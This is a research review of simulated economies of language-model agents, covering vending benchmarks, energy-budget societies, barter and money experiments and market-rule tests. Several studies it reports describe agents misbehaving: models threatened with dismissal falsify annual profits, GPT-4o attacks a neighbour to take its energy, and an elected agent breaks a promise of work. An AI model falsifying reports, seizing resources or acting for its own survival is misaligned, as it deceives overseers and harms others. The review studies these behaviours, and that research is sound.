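# Simulating AI agents that earn money, form companies and hire sub-agents: what the demonstrations show for governance research

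## What these simulations are and where they came from

Simulated economies of AI agents are computer experiments in which programs built on large language models control money or some other scarce resource. A large language model is a system that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of writing, and other software can use that text to place an order or send a payment. The programs buy stock, set prices, take paid work, lend, vote and sometimes hand part of a job to another program. Researchers set the conditions, including details such as rent and delivery times, and the model makes the decisions. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, although the method is much older than large language models.

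### One agent, one day

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a single agent in charge of 20 simulated vending machines in Shanghai for 180 days. The agent's system prompt, or standing instructions, gives it 40,000 yuan and the single goal of finishing with the highest possible net assets, meaning cash plus the cost price of all unexpired stock. The prompt explains the costs, shelf lives and permitted price range, and states that no human will approve a plan. It recommends no strategy.

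On the morning of day 1, the agent receives a report showing 39,920 yuan in cash, after the daily fee of 80 yuan, and empty shelves in every machine. The agent can call any of 18 tools, which are commands that the software carries out when the model asks for them. It can, for example, search the catalogue of 1,372 products, change a price, or send staff to fill a machine, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. If the agent orders 600 bottles of water at 2 yuan each, the model writes the name of the ordering tool, the product and the quantity. The simulator checks the form of the request, subtracts 1,200 yuan and records 600 units as in transit. Cash falls to 38,720 yuan, but net assets stay at 39,920 yuan because stock is valued at cost. The agent then calls the tool that ends the day. The simulator calculates the day's sales, which are zero because goods take about three days to arrive,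 charges for any staff visits and issues the next morning's report.

Over 180 days the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, so the software condenses the older parts. The agent therefore also has a notebook for storing information, with a limit of 6,000 characters, which it can read and overwrite and which the software does not condense. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an earlier test with a single vending machine, provided a scratchpad and two small databases for the same purpose. In most of its experiments, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) of its history.

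Researchers rely on the simulator's ledger, its record of balances and transfers, because agents' statements are a poor guide to what happened. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 worlds of six agents each and note that agents may describe loans that never change a balance, or promise access to work that they have no power to assign. A search of the messages by wording alone turned up 169 apparent promises, but these included requests and hypothetical remarks. Zhang and Shang therefore counted a promise as broken only if the ledger and election records showed that the agent who made it had won office, controlled the assignments and withheld the task even though the stated conditions had been met. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) apply a stricter accounting rule to their simulated town of 100 agents. The change in each agent's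 wallet and bank balance must equal the sum of its recorded transactions, to the rupee, and money enters or leaves the town only through recorded accounts for tourists and for the government.

### Two meanings of "agent"

In AI research, an agent is a program that lets a language model act. Backlund and Petersson describe the simplest version as a loop in which the model receives the task and the results so far, calls a tool, and uses the result to make its next call. In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as a manager acts for shareholders. Economists study this relationship because the agent usually knows more about their own actions than the principal does, and may have different interests.

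A program that shops for a customer is an agent in both senses of the word, because it acts on its own and on someone else's behalf. Many simulated agents are agents only in the first sense. In one of Zhang and Shang's worlds, for example, nobody employs the six agents, and they can spend or give away what they earn. This difference matters when applying results to commercial software, which normally has an owner who started it and can switch it off.

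AI agents can also become principals, so the old problem of supervising someone else's work can arise with no human on either side. In *Vending-Bench* the main agent cannot operate the vending machine directly and has to instruct a sub-agent, a second AI agent with tools for stocking shelves and collecting cash. A separate tool lets the main agent ask afterwards what the sub-agent did. Backlund and Petersson noticed in the logs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked, whereas the other models generally gave instructions without following up.

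### What researchers use them for

Some researchers want simulated agents that can substitute for people. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) set out to build "believable proxies of human behavior", and the natural test of such a simulation is whether people would have done the same thing. An economist with the same purpose hopes to learn how households would respond to a tax cut without enacting one.

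Other researchers study AI agents for their own sake, so if two agents strike a bargain over scarce work, it doesn't matter whether two people would have done the same. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue for treating populations of agents as a distinct object of science. To count as a society, the members must have their own objectives, live under shared rules, decide for themselves, and be numerous and interconnected enough to produce patterns that no individual explains. A planner, a coder and a reviewer who jointly write software don't qualify, because they serve one common goal. Two or three agents haggling over a price don't qualify either. Lee and colleagues hold that no existing system does, and worlds of six agents would hardly do so. They also concede that cause and effect are harder to establish in more complex societies, which is a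 fair reason to start small.

A benchmark is a standardised test that gives a model a score. *AutoVend* and *Vending-Bench* are benchmarks of business skill, and the score is the money at the end of the run. *AutoVend* compares this with the result of a conventional inventory-control program, and *Vending-Bench* with that of one person working for five hours. Neither measures whether the agent behaves like a human shopkeeper, and neither simulates a society. *AutoVend* uses a formula to simulate customers. Shi and colleagues fitted it to six months of sales from 99 real machines, but chose the customers' sensitivity to price themselves.

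The same result can mean different things depending on which of these purposes a simulation serves. In nine runs of their town with the model Qwen3.8-27B, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 of the 100 agents, who spent only 3 to 4% of it, whereas human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall. The simulation therefore fails as a stand-in for households, but for someone who expects AI agents to hold their own budgets, the result is a finding about how one model handles money. The governance of AI agents depends mostly on this second kind of reading and on measured business skill, so the rest of this report focuses on studies of AI agents as economic actors and on business benchmarks.

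These simulations raise the question of how much the designers put in. A supplied institution is a market, firm, office or rule that the researchers built into the world, rather than one the agents made. Zhang and Shang supplied elections, paid tasks and a command for transferring energy, the currency of their worlds, but no command for lending. Across the 24 worlds, which ran on GPT and DeepSeek models, they still found 20 loans, in which one agent sent energy, the messages mentioned a debt, and energy came back within a day. The elections therefore show how agents use an office that somebody else designed, while the loans are at least partly the agents' own work, though the text used to train language models already describes loans.

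### From coins on graph paper to language models

All of these simulations use agent-based modelling, in which researchers specify individual actors and how they interact, then observe how the whole system behaves. "Agent" has an even broader meaning in this field, and can refer to a household, a firm or a tree in a forest. In a famous early example from 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling used coins on graph paper, rather than a computer, to represent residents who move when too few of their neighbours are like them. Neighbourhoods separated sharply even when every resident would have accepted a mixed one, although the rule didn't specify that outcome.

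In the 1990s Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape, in which simulated creatures gather sugar from a grid, burn some of it every turn and die when they run out. Later versions added trade, combat and disease. Zhang and Shang's agents live under much the same rules. They lose 3 units of energy a day and 0.08 for every call to the model, and drop out at zero. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents pay for each token they generate, at a higher rate for larger models, so an agent that thinks at length about a job can spend more than it earns from it.

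Economists developed the method into a field called agent-based computational economics, and Leigh Tesfatsion set out much of its research programme. The modeller sets the starting conditions and then lets events follow from the actors' interactions. Standard economic models usually assume that markets settle into equilibrium, whereas in these models equilibrium occurs only if the interactions produce it. Axtell used the approach to simulate how firms form from individual workers. In 2020 a team at the software company Salesforce went further with the AI Economist, in which simulated workers learned by trial and error how to earn, while a second learning program set their taxes.

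*Generative Agents* brought language models into these simulations. Park and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph biography for each of 25 characters in a small game town and used the model behind ChatGPT to choose their actions over two simulated days. Since the model could not process a character's whole past at once, the software kept a written log of experiences and retrieved entries by relevance, recency and importance. It also periodically prompted the model to draw general conclusions from the log, a step called reflection, and to write plans. Both were added to the log. The researchers told one character to want a Valentine's Day party. She and others passed on invitations, and several characters turned up at the right time. Removing observation, reflection or planning each made the characters' answers in interviews less believable. The characters also embellished their memories and spoke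 too formally.

In 2024, two projects extended the idea to economics and to larger numbers of agents. EconAgent used language models as households in a macroeconomic simulation, where the designers had built in labour, consumption, finance and taxation. It did not conserve money from one transaction to the next, as Regmi and colleagues note, so payments are hard to trace through the system. In Project Sid, the company Altera ran groups of up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. Altera reported that the agents took up different occupations and amended shared rules, under a constitution that the designers had written.

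### What changed when the rules went away

An actor in any of these models can be written as a decision rule, a = π(s), where s is the situation the actor sees, a is the action it takes and π is the rule that maps s to a. Schelling wrote π himself. The Salesforce team wrote a reward, and a learning algorithm found π. With a language model, π lies in the billions of numerical settings of a system that a company trained for other purposes, and the researcher only steers it with a prompt. The researcher no longer writes the behaviour, which answers an old complaint that agent-based models only return what the modeller put in, but the researcher also does not know the behaviour in advance.

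*AutoVend* allows a direct comparison between language models and an inventory-control program whose designers can read every rule. The program ended with about 209,000 yuan on average over three differently seeded versions of the world, and its results varied by 1.1% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Each of the five language models ran three times in the same version, and their results varied by about 11% for the steadiest models and by 46% for Kimi K3. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but the gap is wide, so a single run of a language-model economy is a poor guide to the next one.

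*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that one run of a thousand-agent society can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours, but questions whether the expense is always necessary. Most of the questions researchers ask concern aggregate behavior, and the paper reproduces eight published simulations, including EconAgent and the *Generative Agents* town, by copying responses from a stock of real model decisions. If that holds up, some questions can be studied without running a live model in every agent. Live models would still be needed to study an unforeseen move by one agent, such as a broken promise.

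The institutions in these simulations have changed much less than the actors. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) screened 7,836 papers with the help of language models, checked doubtful cases by hand, and kept 737 that simulate an economy by modelling its individual actors. The number of papers rises steeply around 2024 and 2025, and most of the increase comes from simulations with fixed-rule, learning and language-model agents. Simulations in which the rules of the economy evolve in response to the agents are still rare.

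### Why governance researchers care

Agents already spend money outside the laboratory. *AgentBank* (Xiang et al., 2026) describes agents that buy data, computing and other agents' services with limited human involvement, and a growing set of payment protocols that let them do so. The x402 protocol attaches a small payment in digital currency to each web request a program makes, and AP2 passes a user's authorisation on to the merchant. An agent with a balance can therefore buy, sell or hire before a court or regulator has settled whether its owner, the model's developer or someone further up the chain of hiring is responsible for the result. Backlund and Petersson add that many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require it to acquire capital first. Checking each agent alone may also miss harm that arises between agents, as when competing sellers divide a market without being told to.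 Simulations let researchers look for these problems without putting real money at risk.

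## Giving agents resources: budgets, work and survival

Money in a simulation may not matter to a language model just because it is labelled "money". *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) accepts that populations of language-model agents readily form conventions and communities, but argues that cooperation and cheating exist only among parties who could do better for themselves by acting against the group. Even the crude imaginary residents in Schelling's segregation model had an interest in who lived next door, but language-model agents have no such interest unless a designer gives them something to lose.

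Designers usually give agents resources through a budget. An agent starts with a balance, loses some of it as time passes and when it uses the model, earns more by working, and may be able to give some away. The unit can be yuan, energy (in Zhang and Shang's worlds) or compute credits (in Emergence World, a set of simulated towns). The researcher chooses all of these settings, including what happens when the balance reaches zero, and the choices can determine whether agents help one another, compete or run out of resources.

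### One agent's accounts

Zhang and Shang write the rule for an agent's energy as a single equation:

Eᵢ(t+1) = max{0, Eᵢ(t) − c·qᵢ − b·aᵢ + Σⱼ xᵢⱼ·wⱼ·yᵢⱼ + Σₖ (zₖᵢ − zᵢₖ)}

Here Eᵢ(t) is the energy of agent i on day t. The agent loses c for each of its qᵢ calls to the model, and a further b on days when the daily charge applies to it (aᵢ = 1, otherwise 0). It earns the reward wⱼ for task j only if it held the assignment (xᵢⱼ = 1) and an automatic checker accepted its answer (yᵢⱼ = 1). The last term is the energy it received from other agents minus the energy it gave them. Energy cannot fall below zero, and transfers only move it between agents, so completed work is the only source of new energy.

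Each agent starts with 38 units and pays 3 units a day (b) plus 0.08 units per call (c). In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents made 18,349 calls over 791 agent-days. That is about 23 calls per agent per day, which cost about 1.9 units. An agent therefore spends nearly 4.9 units a day on average, and without income it would last about 8 days of a 25-day run.

The only work is three cybersecurity puzzles a day from a public Google collection, which pay 14, 22 and 34 units. Solving the easiest keeps an agent going for almost three more days, and solving the hardest for seven. Six agents together spend about 29 units a day, so a group that solved just the hardest puzzle every day could have kept all its members going. The agents solved 62 puzzles in 12 worlds, about five per world. These earned them 944 units, roughly a quarter of what they spent, so they lived mostly off their starting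 balance, and the average agent lasted 11 days. The severity of such a world thus depends on the model's skill as well as on the settings, and a model that was good at these puzzles would earn more than it needed under the same equation.

### Work, and the power to hand it out

Zhang and Shang first ran one world with daily charges, elections, a public supply of resources and a command for transferring energy, but no paid work. The agents sent 83 messages, and their leaders drew on the public supply eight times, taking the largest available pack seven times, but nobody transferred any energy. In the 12 worlds with puzzles, agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units. The average transfer was only about half of one day's charge, but a gift that small could determine whether an agent stayed active. Agents with too little energy to cover the next daily charge received 34 of the transfers, and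 in 30 of those cases the recipient was still active after the charge.

Zhang and Shang conclude that a balance, a vote and a way to pay were not enough to produce exchange in the world without work. One world is weak evidence for this, especially since two of the 12 worlds with work also had no transfers. All six agents in the world without work dropped out with energy left, because they hit a separate limit on model calls. Zhang and Shang point out that the agents could therefore have given some away. But the agents had little reason to ask for energy if none of them was short of it.

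The 12 worlds with work were also an experiment on political power. In six of them, the agents elected an allocator, who decided which agents got the day's puzzles. In the other six, they campaigned and voted in the same way, but the winner was a figurehead and the software handed out the work at random. Half the worlds in each group ran on GPT models and half on DeepSeek models.

Zhang and Shang measure inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients over the run, one for the puzzles assigned so far and one for current energy. Each coefficient runs from 0, when all agents have the same, to near 1, when one has everything. Inequality was 0.085 higher under an allocator (0.122 for GPT and 0.047 for DeepSeek). To test whether chance could explain this, they considered all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds within each model family. Ten of these produced a difference at least as large, giving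 an exact p-value of 0.025, which just meets the threshold they had registered.

The increase was almost entirely in energy (0.149) rather than in the number of puzzles assigned (0.020). Agents that have dropped out count as having zero energy, so the energy measure also reflects who survived. Allocators gave themselves more of the work than figureheads received, but they also left work unassigned on fewer days. With allocators, the longest period any agent went without an assignment was 1.5 days shorter on average.

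The allocator's power also let candidates promise work to other agents. Agents made 10 promises of work tied to an election in the allocator worlds and none in the figurehead worlds, where no winner could have kept such a promise. One candidate promised a supporter one of the three daily puzzles, won, and assigned all three to other agents. It later admitted to the supporter that it had left that agent out.

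### Changing the words and changing the rules

Zhang and Shang ran another 12 worlds, in three groups of four, to test how much of this depended on the prompt. Each group had two GPT worlds and two DeepSeek worlds, which they compared with allocator worlds that had the same random seeds.

In one group of worlds, the researchers removed the sentence telling agents to survive but kept the charges and the consequence of reaching zero. Each of the four worlds still lost all six agents, and gifts that kept a recipient alive rose by 0.5 per world. In another group, the researchers replaced political terms with neutral symbols, and agents still competed for the right to assign work.

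In the remaining group, they made energy symbolic. Agents could still see and transfer their balances, but running out had no effect, and every agent reached day 25. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, and gifts that kept a recipient going fell from 12 to none. Agents still competed for work, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work. Zhang and Shang conclude that economic organisation follows the rights and consequences that the software enforces, rather than labels or the prompt's wording.

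The fall in transfers is large, but 39 of the 40 that disappeared are the difference between two pairs of GPT worlds. The DeepSeek agents had made almost none to begin with. The end of life-saving gifts is also partly a matter of definition, since nobody can rescue an agent that is in no danger. The whole increase in promises came from DeepSeek worlds, which also kept all their agents for the full 25 days and so had more elections in which to make promises.

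The wording may have encouraged lending. Two GPT worlds account for 12 of the 20 loans in the whole study, and both were reference worlds for these comparisons. The matching GPT worlds without the survival sentence had no loans, and neither did those with neutral political terms. But the two worlds with loans may just have been unusual, and comparing two worlds with two others can't settle the question. Either explanation weakens the case that AI agents generally invent lending for themselves.

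Zhang and Shang's evidence supports a narrower claim, that enforced consequences changed behaviour more than these particular changes of wording did. They tested groups of six agents, two model families and one kind of work. The work was solving puzzles with a single checkable answer, so there could be no disputes over quality, and the agents produced nothing that another agent would want to buy.

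### When a sentence makes the difference

Deleting a sentence about survival is a mild intervention, since the agents can still see their energy running down. *The Energy Society* changes the goal in the prompt. Over 30 rounds, five small open models attempt exam questions worth 200 to 800 units of energy. Each agent's goal is to maximise its own energy in the competitive version, and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative version. An agent that runs out of energy can restart only if another agent donates some.

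The charge for a model call is C = k·T·S^α, where T is the number of tokens the model generates, S is its size in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is 0.5. A thousand tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. The two largest models also generated more tokens, and they ran out of budget in every run of both versions.

Each version ran five times. No agent donated under the competitive goal. Under the cooperative goal, the two largest models received 59 donations between them. Gemma4-E4B, one of the smaller models, used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of budget in two of the five runs. No agent in the cooperative version earned more than it spent, because the donors were restarting the models that were worst at covering their own spending.

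When the researchers set α to zero, which removes the penalty for model size, no agent ran out of resources and none donated under either goal. This also made every token cheaper, by half for the smallest models and by two thirds for the largest, so it tested the effect of a richer economy as much as that of equal prices. Still, the two results are consistent, in that the risk of running out gave agents an occasion to donate and the wording of the goal determined whether they did.

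The competitive goal produced little open hostility. In a variant that let agents spoil a job for everyone at a cost of 10 units, only one model did so, four times in all. However, sabotage also used up the agent's action for the round, so its main loss was the chance to earn. Agents found ways to be selfish that required less sacrifice, such as asking rivals for donations, and they more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward.

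In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), the scarce resource is the number of turns an agent has for its own task. Agents did favours for others at a rate of 86% with 15 turns, 43% with eight and zero with four, although they still completed 98% of their own tasks with four. An instruction to help where possible raised the rate to 87%, about the same as with 15 turns, without adding any turns. The agents had therefore been able to help even when turns were scarce.

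Wording can have just as large an effect when agents fight over resources. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape. They gave the agents no goal of survival, but told them that agents die when their energy runs out and can kill others to take their energy. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". These percentages would fit five attacks in six trials without the sentence and one in six with it.

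Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence, and GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. Such an instinct would be odd, because several models lack it and a remark about games can largely suppress it in another. The results are at least as consistent with models responding to the kind of story the prompt seems to describe.

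Researchers can also threaten an agent only in the prompt, for example by telling it that it must earn real money to survive. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave four models no balance to run down, but told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal and that they might not be fully monitored. The models then reported a company's annual results. In five repeats per model, every report was accurate in the two profitable years, but by the third year of losses three of the models faked a profit in 80% of reports and the fourth in 40%. The threat was the same in good years and bad, so the comparison can't separate its effect from a general tendency to hide bad news. It does show that models can behave very differently without any enforced consequence.

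A language model learns about its balance by reading text, so describing a consequence to an agent and enforcing it differ less than they first appear to. Enforcement ensures that an agent with no money stops acting, whatever its model outputs. Similarly, a spending limit on a commercial agent will cap what the agent can buy regardless of the model, but how the agent behaves as it nears the limit will probably depend on the model and the prompt.

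### What happens at zero

In Zhang and Shang's worlds, an agent that reaches zero is removed permanently, but in *The Energy Society* another agent can revive it. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated online shop, ends a run only after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn bank account. The account was overdrawn at least once in 17 of 90 runs, and ten of those runs ended in bankruptcy. Sales revenue takes at least two weeks to become available, and two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before they had received any.

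The agent could have avoided an overdraft on 66 of the 177 overdrawn days by moving money to the bank from the shop's wallet, which already held enough to cover the shortfall. The agent also has no tool that shows how many bad mornings it has had in a row. Bankruptcy in this test therefore partly measures whether an agent keeps track of its cash, which is useful but different from running a profitable shop.

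Some researchers build the charge into a system that runs outside a simulation. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the agent exists on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The protocol deducts a fee from the agent's account in every cycle without the agent's approval, and rejects the cycle if the account is below a set minimum. The agent cannot yet earn the money back.

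*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition that such an agent would have to meet. Over a day or a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

An agent's costs include inference, which is running the model, and retries, which are calls wasted on failed attempts. Zhang and Shang's equation includes the cost of model calls and time, but has no separate term for tools or transaction fees. An agent that breaks even in a simulation may therefore lose money outside it.

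In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with real budgets for about twelve weeks. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models and had internet access but no assigned task. The budget started at 600 dollars, each model call reduced it, and the rules treated running out as death. Early on, the software woke the first agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

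No agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of 15 dollars a day. An agent first earned its own income on day 85, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of its essays. Masumori and colleagues attribute the low earnings both to the agents' limited ability to organise sustained work and to websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human.

*OpenLife* shows less about how agents respond to budget pressure. In late April the team removed an instruction forbidding the agents to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and told them that they were artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply. The team also kept changing the software, often at the agents' request, and acknowledges that it can't separate these influences.

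When the *OpenLife* agents ran out of money, the researchers chose to keep them running. This put the agents in the position of a firm that expects someone to cover its losses. Economists call this a "soft budget constraint". Conversely, *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that a self-funding agent still depends on a particular host or account, and that whoever shuts that down can disable the agent however much money it has.

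## Trade between agents: barter, money and market rules

Zhang and Shang's agents could give energy away but had no goods to exchange. Barter needs two parties who each hold something the other wants, which economists call a coincidence of wants, and such a partner can be hard to find. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas give the example of Alex, who grows apples and wants chickens. Rohit keeps chickens but wants an electric toothbrush, so the two can't swap.

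A short calculation shows how rarely it holds. Suppose that N agents each own one good, and that each wants one of the other N − 1 goods, chosen at random. The chance that two particular agents want each other's goods is 1/(N − 1)². There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that can swap directly is:

N(N − 1)/2 × 1/(N − 1)² = N/(2(N − 1))

This comes to 0.57 pairs for 8 agents, 0.55 for 12 and 0.51 for 50. On average, about one agent can get the right good in a single swap, however large the market is. A larger market only gives each agent more partners to ask, since 8 agents form 28 pairs and 12 form 66.

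Everyone else needs a chain of trades. If a third person, Maya, has a toothbrush and wants apples, Rohit can accept Alex's apples and trade them to her. The apples are then a medium of exchange, which QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* defines as a good that people accept because they can pass it on later. A closed chain of k agents takes k − 1 swaps, and in every swap but the last, someone has to accept a good they don't want and rely on the rest of the chain. Money removes the need for chains because Alex can sell his apples to anyone and pay Rohit with the proceeds.

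Fradkin and Horton expect AI agents to greatly reduce the cost of searching and bargaining. In the extreme version of this idea, the "Coasean singularity", most market frictions disappear. Agents that could find every useful chain of barter trades might not need money. Krishnan and Imas set out to test this.

### Barter, IOUs and an exchange

In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, each agent starts with its own good and wants another. An agent takes one action per round and succeeds if it gets the good it wants. They do not say how they assigned the wants. If there was one unit of each good, each agent must have wanted a different one, because every agent succeeded in the last version of the experiment. The expected number of direct swaps is still about one half under that assignment.

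The agents first traded by barter, which worked when there were few of them, but the success rate fell below 50% with 8 to 12. Adding a central planner to give the agents the overview they lacked helped only slightly. Next, the agents could write IOUs, or promises to pay later. A few more trades went through, but the improvement didn't carry over to larger groups. Finally, the agents used an exchange where they could post bids and offers in a common unit of money. The success rate rose to 100%, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

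The IOUs never became money, which would have required an agent to accept someone's IOU in order to pay a third agent with it. When a reader asked what had gone wrong, Krishnan replied that the agents "never made the leap" unless he told them explicitly that something was money. Yet the models could explain in conversation that using IOUs as money was the smart thing to do.

Much simpler programs than language models have learned to use money. In 1990 the economists Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent simulated traders in an economy with no coincidence of wants. Each trader was a set of if-then rules, and rules that led to good results gained influence. The replication *Money as a Medium of Exchange* describes how the traders learned to use one of the goods as money. Repeated trades gave them more chance to learn than the language models had. Their problem was also easier, because the good they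 passed on was useful in itself, whereas an IOU has value only if the agent that issued it honours it. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticises the line of models that the 1990 simulation belongs to for treating money as a commodity that makes barter easier, a view that does not fit state-issued money well.

Readers of the essay similarly objected that the agents had little reason to invent anything, because they had no memory of failed swaps, no reputation to lose and no deadline. Another reader pointed out that the failures of current models are weak evidence about more capable ones. The models may also tend to avoid trade in general. *Homo Agenticus*, a later essay on the same blog, describes them as "autarkic by default", meaning that they tend to finish a job alone rather than ask, negotiate or wait. The limit of one action per round can only have made this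 worse, since it stops an agent from approaching many partners at once, which software should be able to do better than people.

Krishnan and Imas compare the planner's results to the problems Friedrich Hayek saw in central planning. Hayek argued that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered across an economy. But a planner who knows what every agent has and wants can solve this game by listing which agent should get each good, and an ordinary program could do that for a thousand agents almost instantly. If the planner had this information, its poor results came from the models or from the way they had to carry out the plan.

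The exchange, however, made the problem very easy. Krishnan and Imas acknowledge that they assumed it would work smoothly, and that real exchanges face shortages of cash and differences in computing power. In the run with eight agents, the exchange handled 23 messages in each direction and prices never moved, so the agents did not have to discover what anything was worth. In *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (2005) argues that calculating the right prices centrally is too demanding to be a plausible picture of a real economy. He contrasts it with trade in small, temporary groups, where prices vary from one deal to the next.

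The exchange also introduced a common currency and a central place to trade at the same time. The planner version had a centre but no currency, and no version tested a currency alone, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Krishnan and Imas describe the models only as state of the art and don't say in the text how many runs they did, so their percentages illustrate the argument but are weak as measurements.

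### One market under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the agents and their interests the same and changed only the rules of exchange. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once per period. A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which the price divides between them. The total is largest when the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers:

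(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

Any single price between 65 and 70 would produce this outcome, because exactly three buyers and three sellers would accept it. The agents don't know this because they see only their own value or cost and the results of earlier periods.

In the call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or asking price, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In the posted-offer market, sellers post prices and buyers simultaneously pick one seller each. The posted-bid market reverses these roles. In the continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order and can accept an existing offer or post their own. In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, each names one price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

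Chupilkin ran ten five-period markets for each combination of rules and model. The table gives the surplus as a percentage of the maximum, then the average number of trades, where three is best.

| Rules | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 2.42 |
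| Posted offer | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 1.52 |
| Posted bid | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 1.91 |

The best and worst rules are 32 percentage points apart. Averaged over all five rules, the best and worst models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are 24 points apart. The result depends on the combination of model and rules, since Gemini was perfect in the call market but by far the worst model in the continuous double auction. A benchmark that used only one of these markets could therefore rank the models very differently from one that used another.

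The rules also determined who gained more from trade. Buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. In both cases, the agents that set the prices gave most of the surplus to the other side, which would cost a business money if it used such an agent to set its prices.

The agents could not have captured all of the lost surplus. In bilateral bargaining, random pairing can match the buyer who values the good most with the seller whose costs are highest. Each of the 16 possible pairs meets a quarter of the time, and the gains from all the profitable pairs add up to 405, so agents who never missed a profitable trade would average about 101, or 84% of the maximum. Gemini's 81% is close to that limit, while the average of 56% is about two thirds of it. In the posted-offer market, buyers who all choose the cheapest seller produce a single trade,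 which may partly explain the low number of trades there. Capturing the full surplus is much easier in the call market, where eight one-line programs that reported their true values and costs would achieve 100%.

Chupilkin's study has no human markets for comparison. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic double-auction experiments with language models instead of people. The models' markets approached the equilibrium price more slowly than human markets or never reached it, and they lost more of the possible gains from trade. Behaviour differed between model families and between buyers and sellers. When agents decided to close a deal instead of adjusting their price again, their written reasoning shifted from strategic to urgent language. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines the same question for rules that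 pair participants with each other.

### Shopping through agents

The agents in the experiments above know what they are trading and who is in the market, whereas a shopper has to find sellers, ask questions and decide which claims to believe. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's open-source simulation, models this kind of shopping with agents on both sides. Each customer has an assistant agent that can search, send messages and pay, and each business has a service agent that answers questions and proposes orders. The businesses are fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one has 33 customers and 99 businesses. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

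A customer's benefit from a purchase is U = V × F − P, where V is what the order is worth to the customer (set at twice the average price), F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. For example, a customer might want a dish that costs 11 dollars on average, at a restaurant with live music. Buying it for 11 dollars at a suitable restaurant leaves the customer 11 dollars better off. At a restaurant without music, the customer loses 11 dollars, however good the food is. The search results don't show whether a restaurant has music, so the assistant has to ask.

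When assistants had to write their own search queries, those running on the leading commercial models did better than a rule that always picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the software gave them the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, while Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

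Assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received, in 60 to 100% of cases depending on the model and type of business, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the smallest advantage they found. They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

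It is less certain that early acceptance harms customers. A companion test of whether the order of search results mattered used three identical businesses. If their proposals were also identical, an assistant lost nothing by taking the first. Bansal and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that early acceptance helps explain why longer lists did harm, since assistants that talk to more unsuitable businesses receive more bad early offers.

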